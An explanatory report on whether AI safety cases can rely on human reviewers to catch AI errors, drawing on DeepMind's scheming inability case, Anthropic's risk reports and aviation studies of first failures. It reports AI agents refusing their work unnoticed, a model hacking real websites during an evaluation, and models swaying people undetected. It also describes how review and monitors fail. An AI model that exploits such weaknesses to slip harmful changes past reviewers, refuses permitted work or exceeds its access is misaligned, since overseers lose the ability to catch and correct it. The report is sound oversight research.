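# Unexpected Failures and the Assumption That Human Reviewers Will Catch AI Errors in Safety Cases

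## What does it mean to assume that a human reviewer will catch an AI error?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers in nuclear power, aviation and rail have long written safety cases, and AI developers have begun to write them for models and for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions on their own. A safety case often includes an oversight claim, which is that someone will review or watch what the system does and will notice and stop a serious error. Whether this claim is true depends a good deal on circumstances, such as how long the system has worked well and whether the person has any reason to expect a fault.

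Suppose an engineer at a robotics company reviews code written by an AI agent, and the company has argued in its safety case that she will catch dangerous errors. The agent submits about 40 changes each working day. She reads every one, sometimes asks for a clearer name or an extra test, and approves it. After six months and some 5,000 changes, she has found no serious faults. Then the agent submits a change that, under an unusual combination of sensor readings, lets a robot arm move at full speed while a person stands within reach. The code is tidy, the automated tests pass, and the changes before and after it are fine.

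The example is invented, but *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) works through a similar scenario, in which a fictional company wants a coding agent to write product code for robots that share a workspace with people. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Stephen Barrett, Robin Bloomfield and others, 2026) cites two cases in which a single accepted change caused great harm. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed erroneous code that sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Neither case involved an AI agent, but in both, ordinary controls failed on a deployment path that led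 straight into live systems, and coding agents increasingly work on such paths.

### How a safety case is built

The British nuclear industry formally introduced the safety case in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Other industries adopted it after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s weakened confidence in the older method, which treated a plant or vehicle as safe if its makers had followed the design rules. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts: objectives, argument, evidence and scope. The objectives are the top claims. In the paper's sketch for an AI system, the top claim is that the yearly probability of an event with 1,000 or more deaths stays below one in ten million. The argument consists of smaller claims and the reasons they together support the top claim. *A Structured Approach to Safety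 Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes an argument as a bridge from what people know or assume to the claim. The evidence includes test results and expert judgements. The scope sets the conditions under which the safety case holds, including who uses the system, for how long, and with which safeguards.

For the robotics company, the top claim might be that the agent's code will cause no more than some very small number of serious injuries a year. That claim would rest on three others: that the agent seldom writes a dangerous fault, that automated tests stop some of those faults, and that engineers catch most of the rest, which is the oversight claim. The company might support the oversight claim with a trial in which engineers reviewed code containing seeded errors, which are known errors planted to test or train reviewers.

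A safety case can also assume oversight less visibly, as part of its scope. Buhl and colleagues include assumptions about how well safeguards work in a safety case's scope, and the deployment they sketch has an AI assistant that flags suspected misuse to a member of staff. An author who treats that person's review as a background condition may never show how often the reviewer makes the right call, even though the safety case's conclusion depends on it.

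By convention, a system counts as unsafe until its developer argues convincingly that it is safe. The argument must also concern outcomes, so the top claim needs support from a claim such as "Engineers catch at least 95% of dangerous faults before release." The claim that "an engineer reviews every change" is not enough, because it describes a procedure and can be true even when most dangerous faults get through.

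A defeater is a doubt that would break a step of the argument if it held. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small drone whose makers claim that it can fly safely in current wind conditions. The defeater is the exception "unless there is unexpected wind shear or turbulence higher up". Claims about human oversight can have defeaters of the same form. For example, the engineer will notice a dangerous fault unless she has learned to read quickly after reviewing 5,000 good changes. The developer can answer the defeater with evidence, change the system so that the defeater no longer applies, or state the remaining risk and defend accepting it.

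### Four forms of oversight

*Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues on a 2025 research seminar, defines human oversight as monitoring and intervening in AI-supported tasks to reduce risk sufficiently. It adds that the overseer needs, among other things, access to the relevant information and the power to change the outcome. How much information and power a person has depends on when that person checks the AI's work.

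When an agent needs approval before acting, it proposes a step, such as deleting a database or sending a payment, and waits for a reviewer's decision. Catching an error at this point prevents the harm. But the reviewer has to judge a single step, often without seeing what it will lead to, and may get dozens of such requests an hour.

The engineer in the example reviews the agent's finished work before it takes effect, so she can assess it as a whole and send it back. She sees the product but usually little of how the agent arrived at it.

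With live watching, a person follows the agent as it acts and can step in. The person must both notice an error and act before the harm is done. A working group at the seminar considered remote supervisors for fleets of self-driving cars. It left time-critical decisions to the vehicle and had the supervisor handle the situations that the vehicle escalated.

An audit after the fact examines records of what the agent has done, often only a sample of them. It can stop an error from recurring, but it cannot undo harm that is complete. If auditors read one action in twenty, even perfect auditors will find only 5% of errors that happen once. They are much more likely to find a repeated error. If the agent makes the same error 50 times, the chance that at least one instance is in the sample is about 92%.

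A safety case that cites "human oversight" without specifying its form therefore leaves unclear what catching an error would achieve. For each form of oversight, the safety case has to give a separate catch rate, which is the share of real errors that reviewers detect in time to act.

### How many errors get through

The number of serious errors that escape review is, on average, a product of three quantities:

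undetected serious errors = number of actions × error rate × miss rate

The number of faults that get past review depends on the reviewers' catch rate as well as on the agent. Suppose the robotics company has 50 engineers who each review 5,000 changes in six months, and one change in 5,000 carries a dangerous fault. The 250,000 changes then contain about 50 such faults. If the engineers catch 95% of them, two or three reach the robots, compared with 25 if they catch half.

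The company can count actions from its logs and estimate the error rate by testing the agent. The miss rate is harder to measure, because a missed error leaves no entry in the review record. The error may surface later as an accident, or never. The engineer's six months without catching a dangerous fault are weak evidence of her reliability, because good and bad reviewers could easily have the same empty record. If one change in 5,000 contains a dangerous fault, there is a 37% chance that she met none in that time, and then even a perfect reviewer would have an empty record. A reviewer who misses half of all dangerous faults would have one about 61% of the time, and a reviewer who misses every fault would always have one.

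The miss rate depends on the reviewer, the kind of error and the working conditions, so it has to be measured and can't be derived from a specification of the agent. It varies with the time available for each change, the length of the change and how visible the fault is. Reviewers who catch nearly all crude mistakes may catch few subtle ones, so the relevant rate is the one for the mistakes the agent actually makes. The rate also varies with the reviewer's past experience. *Misuse of automation*, by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, reports an experiment with a diagnostic aid in which 20.4% of participants who had never seen the aid fail followed its wrong advice, compared with 4.5% of those who had, although the researchers had warned everyone to check.

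The number of errors an agent makes and the share that reviewers miss may also be linked. Suppose a new agent makes a tenth as many serious errors as the old one, and reviewers miss 50% of them instead of 10% because they almost never see one. Undetected errors would then fall by half, not by the nine-tenths expected from the old miss rate.

### Terms for the ways people miss errors

People detect the first failure they encounter in a system less well, or more slowly, than later ones, which is called the first-failure effect. For example, a commuter whose train has always left from platform 2 goes there on the day it leaves from platform 5, and checks the board after that. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, attributes the poor response to the first failure being totally unexpected.

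Some authors use "first-failure effect" in a different sense. *Learning From the Slips of Others* (de Visser, Beatty and colleagues, 2018) uses it for the lasting effect of a system's first failure on how a person deals with the system, and in particular on trust. Reichenbach and colleagues also observed that trust in their aid dropped sharply after its first failure and less sharply after a second. This loss of trust may well be connected to detection, since people who have lost some trust have a reason to check more. From here on, the term refers only to whether a person notices the first failure, not to what the person does after noticing it.

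The vigilance decrement is the tendency of people to become less likely to notice rare events the longer they watch for them. A lifeguard at a quiet pool is more likely to overlook a struggling swimmer at the end of a long watch than in the first ten minutes. Breaks and rotation are the usual response.

The prevalence effect is the tendency of people to miss a larger share of the things they search for as those things become rarer. It can appear even when someone has just started searching. A cook checking pitted cherries for leftover stones will find most of them when one cherry in ten has a stone, but will miss a larger share when one in 500 does.

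Automation complacency means checking an automated system less after it has been reliable. A driver who has followed a navigation device without trouble for years stops reading road signs and follows the device into a closed street. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* notes that definitions generally agree on three elements: a person monitors an automated system, does so less often than they should, and performs worse as a result. The third element matters because checking less is sensible when little can go wrong. A related term, automation bias, means acting on a machine's advice instead of looking for oneself. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of research on both, treats them as overlapping phenomena in which attention plays the central role.

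A silent failure is one that triggers no alarm, crash or failed test. A refrigerator that stops cooling while its light still comes on has failed silently, and so has an AI agent whose dangerous change passes every test. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* graded such failures by how soon the car would leave the road if the driver did nothing, which is also how long the driver has to notice. It is plausible that people notice larger errors sooner. A review by MITRE, an American research organisation, describes a 1977 simulator experiment in which pilots did so with instrument errors, but only two pilots took part, so the evidence is weak.

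A forewarned test is an evaluation whose participants know, or can easily guess, that errors have been planted. If an office announces a fire drill by email, everyone will be outside in three minutes, but the office will learn little about how people would respond to an unexpected fire. Even without being told, a programmer who is paid to review ten changes and finds bugs in the first two will expect bugs in the other eight.

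All of these terms describe changes in how often people catch errors. In signal detection theory, the standard account of how people pick out faint or doubtful signals, such changes can come from a person's sensitivity or criterion. Sensitivity is how well the person can tell errors from good work, and the criterion is how much evidence they need before reporting an error. If two engineers are equally good at judging code, but one sends a change back at the slightest doubt while the other waits until she is nearly sure, the first will catch more faults and also reject more good changes. A catch rate therefore means little without the false alarm rate, since a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every fault.

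The distinction between sensitivity and criterion also affects what a company should do about a low catch rate. More time or better tools can raise sensitivity. A run of good work by the AI may shift only the criterion. After 5,000 sound changes, the engineer may decide that an odd line is probably fine, when she would have questioned it in her first week. Telling her that a test is under way can temporarily shift the criterion back.

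Suppose the robotics company did run such a test before it wrote its safety case. Its engineers spent two hours on 20 changes, knew that some of them were faulty, and caught nine of the ten seeded errors. The 90% catch rate may be accurate for those two hours but lack external validity, meaning that it may not hold outside the conditions of the test. The safety case applies it to a person who has no warning, has seen thousands of good changes, and may meet one dangerous fault in half a year. Evaluating any oversight claim therefore requires asking whether anyone measured the catch rate under the conditions in which people will rely on it.

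## Which published safety arguments rely on human review, and on what evidence?

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both published arguments that their models are safe enough to use, and both arguments depend in part on people noticing when a model does something harmful. DeepMind supports this assumption by comparing AI systems to human employees. Anthropic cites a rule that people review code, and what its staff have seen while using the models. Neither company bases its argument on measurements of how often human reviewers catch errors.

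### DeepMind's comparison with human employees

In 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for the model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It deals with scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. It argues that even if the model's goals were bad, it could not cause severe harm because the model lacks the necessary abilities.

According to DeepMind, to cause severe harm a scheming model would need both situational awareness and stealth at the level of the most skilled humans. Situational awareness means that the model knows facts about its own deployment and can use them. DeepMind uses tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not have both abilities.

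DeepMind argues that people working under a company's default oversight cannot cause severe harm unless they are exceptionally good at hiding what they do. It applies the same reasoning to an AI system under similar oversight, which it holds to be like such an employee in the ways that matter. If people with ordinary skill at hiding their actions can cause severe harm despite this oversight, the premise is false, and a model could fail every stealth test and still be dangerous.

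DeepMind labels its evidence for the premise "threat modelling and examples". *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports that its six assessors found neither in DeepMind's paper. They found a short paragraph asserting that oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over the company, which they called an "intuitive analogy". The analogy works only if ordinary oversight has prevented severe harm by insiders, companies watch AI agents at least as closely as they watch staff, and AI agents resemble staff in the respects that matter for oversight. In the assessors' view, DeepMind establishes none of these conditions.

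They cite the CrowdStrike and Knight Capital failures as evidence that ordinary oversight does not prevent severe harm. Although both were accidents and DeepMind has deliberate sabotage in mind, the failures still count against the premise, because a control that lets an accidental fault into live systems would probably also let in a deliberate fault that looked the same.

The assessors also wrote three counter-cases, which are arguments that the safety case fails to establish its conclusion. The second counter-case concerns human oversight and has five grounds:

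1. DeepMind does not specify the oversight. The paper leaves open who reviews the model's work, who can approve it, how quickly someone can step in and how they would shut the model down. "Internal deployment" could mean one research team or all of Google, with some 185,000 employees.
2. DeepMind asserts that oversight of people works but does not demonstrate it. Besides CrowdStrike and Knight Capital, the assessors cite the French bank Société Générale, which lost about €4.9 billion in 2008 after a trader hid unauthorised positions.
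3. AI systems differ from employees. They act faster and on a larger scale, many copies can share one flaw, and they can produce more than people can read. A model with superhuman coding skill could also get harmful code past a reviewer who does not understand it, without needing much stealth.
4. Oversight in practice is likely to be weaker than DeepMind assumes. Companies save money by reviewing less, trust in the AI grows over time, and teams relax permission checks to work faster.
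5. Human oversight fails in predictable ways, including automation bias, alert fatigue and time pressure. Reviewers may also have a wrong idea of what the agent can access, or the model's own output may mislead them.

The assessors add that oversight may get worse as AI systems help write the monitors, tests and logs that people use to oversee AI.

In one DeepMind test relevant to how well people notice manipulation, models swayed human decisions without detection 35–56% of the time. This is weak evidence against the premise that human reviewers will catch AI errors. It does not establish how often reviewers catch errors in practice, because the task measured persuasion more than the ability to get a harmful action past a reviewer. The case against the premise also lacks an estimate of how much growing trust or automation bias lowers detection.

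DeepMind raised several of these doubts itself. Its list of defeaters includes the possibilities that people will trust AI more than they trust colleagues and that economic pressure will weaken oversight. The assessors had little contact with DeepMind and could not tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had written it as exploratory research. If it was research, the missing operational detail is easier to excuse. The assessors also regard the gaps as typical of the field.

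### RobotCorp's detection target

Barrett and colleagues started from DeepMind's argument to write a safety case for RobotCorp, a fictional company whose coding agent writes software for robots. Their top claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. They define unacceptable harm as a loss above $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty. They allot a quarter of this risk, 1 in 40,000, to harm from scheming where no person acts with malice. They allot another quarter to the agent's honest mistakes, which a separate safety case outside the project is supposed to cover.

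Three arguments support the scheming claim for harm that reaches people through the robots' code. The first is DeepMind's inability argument, which Barrett and colleagues expect to drop from a later version. The second is that physical limits on the robot should contain the damage from bad code, whatever its cause. The third is that code oversight should stop harmful changes before they are merged into the product's code.

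RobotCorp's safety case also adopted, at first, the premise that oversight works as well on AI as on employees. Barrett and colleagues withdrew the premise because it contained no quantity and no measurement was relevant to it. They reasoned that the premise gave the company no protection because nothing could have proved it wrong.

They replace it with a detection target, E, which is the share of seeded harmful changes that code oversight prevents or detects before the merge, at a false alarm rate the developers can tolerate. They specify an adversary that writes code at least as well as RobotCorp's best reviewer, knows the codebase and the whole review process, and can spread an attack over any number of changes. It cannot alter the environment in which the checks run or the record that links each change to an approved requirement.

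E has no number yet, but it has to follow from the 1 in 40,000. Suppose that the agent makes one harmful attempt in the three months, and that the robot's physical limits fail to contain one harmful change in ten. If the two safeguards fail independently, code oversight can miss at most one attempt in 4,000, so E would have to be at least 99.975%. If there were only a 1% chance that the agent makes an attempt, 97.5% would be enough. These inputs are invented, but Barrett and colleagues assume that the agent is misaligned, so the E that RobotCorp needs is nearer to the higher figure.

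People do only part of the work that E measures. An automatic gate blocks code that does not trace to an approved requirement. Several tools check each change using different methods, and a further analysis looks for harm that arises only from a combination of changes. Two people must also review each safety-relevant change. The engineer who prompted the agent cannot be a reviewer, and reviewers first read the change without seeing the agent's explanation.

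RobotCorp could therefore reach a high E with mediocre reviewers. If the tools stopped 95% of the seeded changes and reviewers caught half of the rest, E would be 97.5%. Barrett and colleagues accept that their rules protect reviewers from being swayed but not from overlooking faults. They rely on the automated tools to catch a fault hidden well enough to get past both reviewers.

Barrett and colleagues propose a trial to measure how well reviewers catch faults, with two groups, only one of which sees the agent's explanations. It would record how many faults each group catches and whether the catch rate drops as reviewers work through more changes. Such a trial can still mislead if the participants expect faults. Barrett and colleagues mark it "to be gathered", as they do all the other evidence for code oversight. They also changed the decision the safety case supports. RobotCorp's head of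 product development now decides whether to pay for building the controls and collecting the evidence, and leaves the decision to deploy for later.

The new target is a clear improvement, because a test can show that the company has missed it. But Barrett and colleagues go too far when they drop the concern that the agent will write more code than people can read. Their reason is that the argument no longer assumes a reviewer can beat the agent. Two people still have to read every safety-relevant change, though, and the more changes there are, the less time they have for each.

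### Anthropic's February 2026 report

Anthropic had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic (2026) says it made this promise because it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. The *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, puts the risk that the model's own harmful actions contribute substantially to a catastrophe at "very low but not negligible".

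The report claims that people must review code before it enters Anthropic's shared codebases, which hold most of the nontrivial code for developing models and running infrastructure but only some research code. It also claims that employees informally report strange behaviour through a button in the app or in internal chat channels, especially in their first few days with a new model. Finally, it claims that Claude does not commonly run any critical part of research and development without frequent human participation and review.

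Anthropic examines eight pathways to catastrophe, such as secret weaknesses in code or poisoned training data, and rates how much monitoring and related safeguards reduce the risk on each. It rates the safeguards as moderate for five pathways and weak for three. It gives more weight to the model's apparent lack of harmful goals, which it rates as strong for three pathways and moderate for the other five. Still, Anthropic says its argument depends on the safeguards for most pathways, and warns that a substantial change in them could raise the risk substantially. It considers moderate safeguards sufficient for some pathways because it expects that catching even a small share of attempts would expose the problem.

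Anthropic acknowledges that the evidence for human detection is thin. It put "only modest effort" into evaluating how reliably people report bad behaviour by the model, and it is not confident that reports would reveal every important kind of problem. Its account of the safeguards describes the procedure for mandatory code review but gives no catch rate.

Anthropic is most candid about the limits of review by users of its coding agent, Claude Code. The tool usually asks the user for permission before running a command that is not on the user's list of allowed commands. Anthropic writes that this check "appears to be weak against even simple attempts" to make a command look relevant to the task. It says users are not very cautious, likely because the overwhelming majority of these reviews turn up nothing malicious. A majority of users also let the agent change code and run simple commands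 without asking.

This is the closest any of these documents comes to describing automation complacency in a company's own staff. It is an observation with a suggested cause, and no experiment supports it. It also doesn't carry over directly to code review, where reviewers can study a whole change and usually have more time than someone who wants an agent to keep working. But code reviewers also see a long run of harmless work, so Anthropic's explanation is a reason to measure how well they review.

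Anthropic has detection rates for the automated supervisor that checks Claude Code's actions, including 91% on 187 synthetic cases. The supervisor flags about 10,000 items a week, other models filter and summarise them, and a researcher reads the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. Anthropic trusts the models that run and score its safety tests primarily because people spent dozens of hours reviewing their output. If those people missed rare errors, the tests could miss them too.

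The report also lists circumstances that would cast doubt on its conclusion. One is that a critical safety or security function runs almost entirely on AI and no experts review the work in enough depth to spot serious problems "sufficiently often". This is in effect a claim about human oversight, and it needs a numerical threshold because without one nobody can tell when the reviewers are no longer good enough.

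Anthropic can fairly answer that no single safeguard has to be reliable, because the model would first have to attempt a harmful change, which would then have to get past the user, the automated checks, the code review and the company's security controls. These safeguards help less if they fail together. A long run of good behaviour by the model could make the person who approves commands, the person who reviews code and the colleague who might report something odd less watchful at the same time. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), also from February, covers all the company's models and describes the same kinds of monitoring and code review.

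### What changed by August 2026

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) covers Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model. It rates the overall risk as very low but higher than for earlier models. Anthropic staff use Mythos Preview more autonomously than any model before it. This matters to Anthropic's argument, which is that harm would be very unlikely if models could not carry out complex tasks reliably and people were heavily involved in reviewing their work, but more likely if models did important technical work with very little oversight.

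The argument also narrowed in scope. In February, Anthropic included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations among the possible causes of sabotage, but the April update leaves out "honest mistakes". A reviewer's miss rate matters for both deliberate sabotage and honest mistakes, and for a company like RobotCorp, an honest mistake in the code may well be the more likely danger.

In its second company-wide Risk Report, published on 14 August 2026, Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low. The blogger thezvi explains in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's separate claims still supported a rating of very low, but it chose the higher rating because it had become less certain.

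Anthropic's August report also expresses the risk from each kind of misalignment as the probability that it occurs, times the expected harm if it does, times the fraction of that harm that remains unmitigated. The reviewers' miss rate would affect the last factor. In his commentary, thezvi accepts this breakdown as accounting but doubts that anyone can measure the factors.

Several incidents from the same report suggest how long a silent failure can last:

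- Filters that should stop a model from helping to build biological weapons did not run on a large body of conversations with contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* calls this the most serious disclosure in the report. A blog commentary, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company had not spotted the eleven-month gap earlier.
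- An evaluation gave a model unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents the model hacked real websites. According to thezvi, Anthropic discovered this only in a large retrospective review, which it began after similar trouble at OpenAI.
- AI agents refused to do their work, and their human operators did not notice until a manual review three days later, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) relates.

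These incidents are evidence against the assumption that someone in a company full of experts will soon notice when something is wrong. In two of the three, people found the problem when they went looking for it. However, none of the incidents tested code review, and we cannot calculate a catch rate from them because nobody knows how many other failures staff caught at once or never found.

Reviewers also have more to read. By August, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code merged into Anthropic's production codebases, Benzinga reports. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's developers each produced on average eight times as much code as they did before the company had coding agents, according to The Decoder. Anthropic cautions that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, but someone has to review the extra code whether or not it is useful. If total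 human review time had stayed the same, each line would get an eighth as much review time as before.

### METR's reviews and OpenAI's safety cases

Outside assessors can test claims like these if a company gives them access. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models and their developers' safety claims, reviewed the section on automated research and development in Anthropic's company-wide February report. Anthropic had concluded in that section that the risk of catastrophe was very low. The company shared unpublished material for METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, in which METR judged that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR (2026) published an original and an updated version of the review and expected Anthropic to revise its public report accordingly.

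The dispute was about what happens if AI automates research, so it does not settle whether Anthropic's reviewers catch errors. It suggests that outsiders with access to a company's evidence can disagree with the company about how much that evidence shows. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in Anthropic's governance, has had the power to request an external review of the company's risk reports. According to thezvi, the Trust did not request one for the August report.

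OpenAI announced in November 2026, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, that it had introduced safety cases. It also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by its own staff, and another before release. In these reviews, people decide whether the model is ready. A company can do this carefully without knowing how well its staff check what the model does once it is in use, so an OpenAI safety case that relies on staff to catch errors would need separate evidence that they can.

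### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants or that banks use to judge creditworthiness. Providers will have to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with oversight measures that fit each system's risk, autonomy and setting.

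The people overseeing the system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, and to watch for anomalies and unexpected performance. They must also be able to interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The article names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to stay aware of it. For systems that use faces or other biometric data to identify people remotely, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions.

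Article 14 sets no minimum for the share of errors that overseers must catch. A provider could warn overseers about automation bias and give them a stop button without knowing how often they would notice an error. The warning may not help much, since some participants in the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues followed the diagnostic aid's wrong advice despite being warned to check it.

These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems classed as high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Writing software is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so Article 14 will not by itself require a company like Anthropic to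 show that its engineers can catch a coding agent's errors.

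## Do people detect the first failure of a reliable system?

People often miss the first failure of a system that has worked well. How often depends on what else they are doing and where the failure appears. Most of the evidence comes from flight simulators and simulated air traffic control, where researchers can let a system run without a fault and then make it fail once. Only a few experiments do this. In most automation studies, the system fails several times in a session, so after the first failure participants know what can go wrong.

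### One failure in half an hour

In *Monitoring an automated system for a single failure*, Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) gave each participant one failure to detect in a 30-minute session. Their flight simulation had three tasks: steering to keep a marker on target, managing fuel, and watching the engines, which an automated system was supposed to keep in order. One group did all three tasks at once, and another only watched the engines. A third group did a simple visual watching task instead of the flight simulation.

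People doing all three tasks were worse at detecting the automation's failure than at detecting engine malfunctions when they controlled the engines manually. More of them noticed the failure when it came in the first 10 minutes than in the last 10, and the same was true of the simple watching task. People who only watched the engines detected the failure equally well early and late.

When a failure comes late rather than early, the person has seen a longer run of good performance and has also been watching for longer. Results from the simple task suggest that time on watch can lower detection even when there is no complex automated system to rely on. Results from the group that only watched the engines suggest that 20 minutes of reliable running is not enough by itself to make people miss a failure. This is mildly encouraging for a reviewer who has no other work to do, but 20 minutes is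 very short compared with the six months of good changes that the robotics engineer had seen.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had already found in 1993 that competing tasks affect how well people detect automation failures. They used the same three tasks but let the automation fail repeatedly. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) reports that participants detected over 70% of malfunctions when they handled the engines by hand. Detection fell substantially when automation handled the engines and participants also had to do the other two tasks, but not when watching the automation was their only task. *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019) describes a similar comparison in which people caught 70% of engine malfunctions by hand and fewer than 40% with automation. Pilots did somewhat better but still caught fewer than 60%.

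None of these experiments compares the first failure a person encounters with a later one. They show that people can easily miss an automation failure, which is necessary for the first-failure effect but does not establish it.

### First events compared with later ones

The largest direct comparison is from studies of pilots. *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009) pooled 25 realistic flight-simulator studies in which something unexpected happened, such as another aircraft entering the runway or a warning light coming on. It compared the first or only unexpected event each pilot met with all later ones. A typical first event came on the last landing of an experiment, after a series of uneventful landings. Pilots missed 48% of first events and 29% of later ones.

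| Where the event appeared | Missed when it was the first | Missed when it came later |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the window | 50% | 23% |
| Inside the cockpit | 41% | 41% |
| All events | 48% | 29% |

The whole difference comes from events outside the window. In *Predicting the unpredictable*, a companion analysis of 26 studies, Hooey, Wickens and colleagues (2009) suggest that pilots may have arrived at the simulator half expecting warnings and faults inside the cockpit, because these are much more common in real flying than obstacles on the runway. If so, the first cockpit event was not a real surprise. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the result.

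Part of the difference for events outside the window comes from a cockpit display. Many of the studies with a surprising event outside also gave pilots a "highway in the sky", which shows the flight path as a tunnel and draws their eyes down. Pilots with this display missed 55% of first events outside, compared with 33% for pilots without it. Pilots without it missed 22% of all outside events, first and later combined. Some first-failure effect therefore probably remains without the display, but it looks smaller than the 27 points in the table.

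The pilots were also mostly not checking the work of an automated system. For example, no machine had been given the job of looking for an unexpected aircraft on the runway. The pooled figures are good evidence that people miss things they do not expect, but weaker evidence about what happens when people stop checking because something else has been doing the work well. Because each study had its own events, pilots and procedures, the studies with first events may also differ from the others in ways that the pooling hides.

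Merlo, Wickens and Yeh (2000) studied a case closer to automated review, in which a display points out a suspected target to someone searching for it. People often failed to notice when this automated cueing first went wrong, but did better with later failures.

Pilots missed 32% of the events overall, even though Hooey and colleagues included only events with a clear onset. They did worse with errors that they could recognise only by thinking about what they read. In some studies, air traffic control sent pilots an instruction that was possible to follow but wrong, such as to turn onto a taxiway that another aircraft was using. Pilots missed 85% of these when the instruction came only as text, and 50% when they also heard it spoken. They missed 54% of text-only instructions that were plainly impossible, such as to climb to an altitude below the current one. A silent failure in otherwise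 sensible work is more like the wrong taxiway instruction than a warning light, because a reviewer has to think about the content to notice it.

Wickens and colleagues could not say how much a first failure delays people who notice it, because too few of the studies recorded response times. Older experiments show that the delay depends heavily on the kind of failure. In one that Gawron describes, 24 pilots took between one and five seconds to respond when a fault rolled the aircraft sharply, but between 13 seconds and more than four minutes when an instrument drifted slowly. Gawron does not separate first failures from later ones in these figures, so some of the delays may come from pilots who were already on the alert.

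### Single failures in simulated air traffic control

Air traffic control suits these experiments because a controller's main job, spotting aircraft that will come too close to each other, is easy to automate in part or in full. Researchers at the University of Western Australia published such an experiment in 2025, in which each of 192 participants encountered a single automation failure.

One form of automation highlighted pairs of aircraft that would come close to each other, including near-misses that needed no action, and left the participant to decide and act. The other form resolved conflicts by itself. Some participants had one form and others had both. The researchers compared the other groups with the one that had only automatic resolution.

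| Automation provided | What failed | Share who missed the failure, compared with resolution only |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighting and resolution | Resolution only | 8 points lower |
| Highlighting and resolution | Both | 15 points higher |
| Highlighting only | Highlighting | 42 points higher |

When the highlighting still worked, people took 23.6 seconds less to find the conflict that the other system had left unresolved. When the highlighting also failed, they did worse than with no highlighting at all. The researchers' explanation is that people relied on the highlights to decide where to look, and so paid little attention to a pair of aircraft without a highlight, however dangerous it was.

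The last row is surprising because the people with the least automation did worst. Although they made every decision themselves and stayed busy with the task, they missed the failure far more often than people whose system normally did everything. Relying on a tool that only points things out may therefore be as risky as relying on one that acts, if people stop looking at what it doesn't point out.

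Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, used very similar tools, but each participant met six failures in 30 conflicts. They tested 204 students, half with highlighting and half with automatic resolution, in three 30-minute scenarios. Here, when the automation missed a conflict, the students with highlighting resolved it faster than those with automatic resolution.

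Highlighting may look bad in one experiment and good in the other because the number of failures differed. After one or two dangerous pairs without a highlight, a participant has learned to search the rest of the screen. The comparison is only suggestive, since highlighting improved speed in the experiment with six failures and led to more misses in the experiment with one. But it shows how a test with repeated failures could lead people to recommend a tool that does badly the first time it fails.

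Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) tested 20 professional air traffic controllers with an aid that detects conflicts. The controllers did better with the aid when it worked. When it failed, they tended to do worse than without it, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.14).

### Why people miss a first failure

To deal with a failure, a person has to look in the right place, recognise that something is wrong, and work out what to do. A run of reliable performance can interfere with each step.

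People become complacent and look less. Gouraud and colleagues review several experiments in which people with automation made fewer eye movements to the raw information than people doing the same task by hand. If someone checks a reading every ten minutes and a fault leaves two minutes to act, a check will fall within those two minutes for only one fault in five, however alert the person is. Their minds can also wander. In a simulator experiment by Casner and Schooler, pilots were more inclined to think about unrelated matters when the automation did more and they did not have to interact with it. Gouraud and colleagues leave open whether complacency causes such mind wandering or results from it.

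People may also look at something and fail to notice that it has changed. Psychologists call this "change blindness", and it is more likely when nobody expects the change. Wickens and colleagues built this into a model of visual attention, in which the chance of noticing an event depends on how much it stands out, how much the person expects it, how much effort it takes to look at it, and how valuable the information is. The model's predictions came within 14 percentage points of pilots' actual miss rates in all six conditions tested.

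The 1972 crash of an Eastern Airlines jet in the Everglades combined these problems. The crew were concentrating on a warning light and did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged and the aircraft was slowly descending. We can't tell from such an accident whether the pilots never looked at the altitude or looked but didn't take it in.

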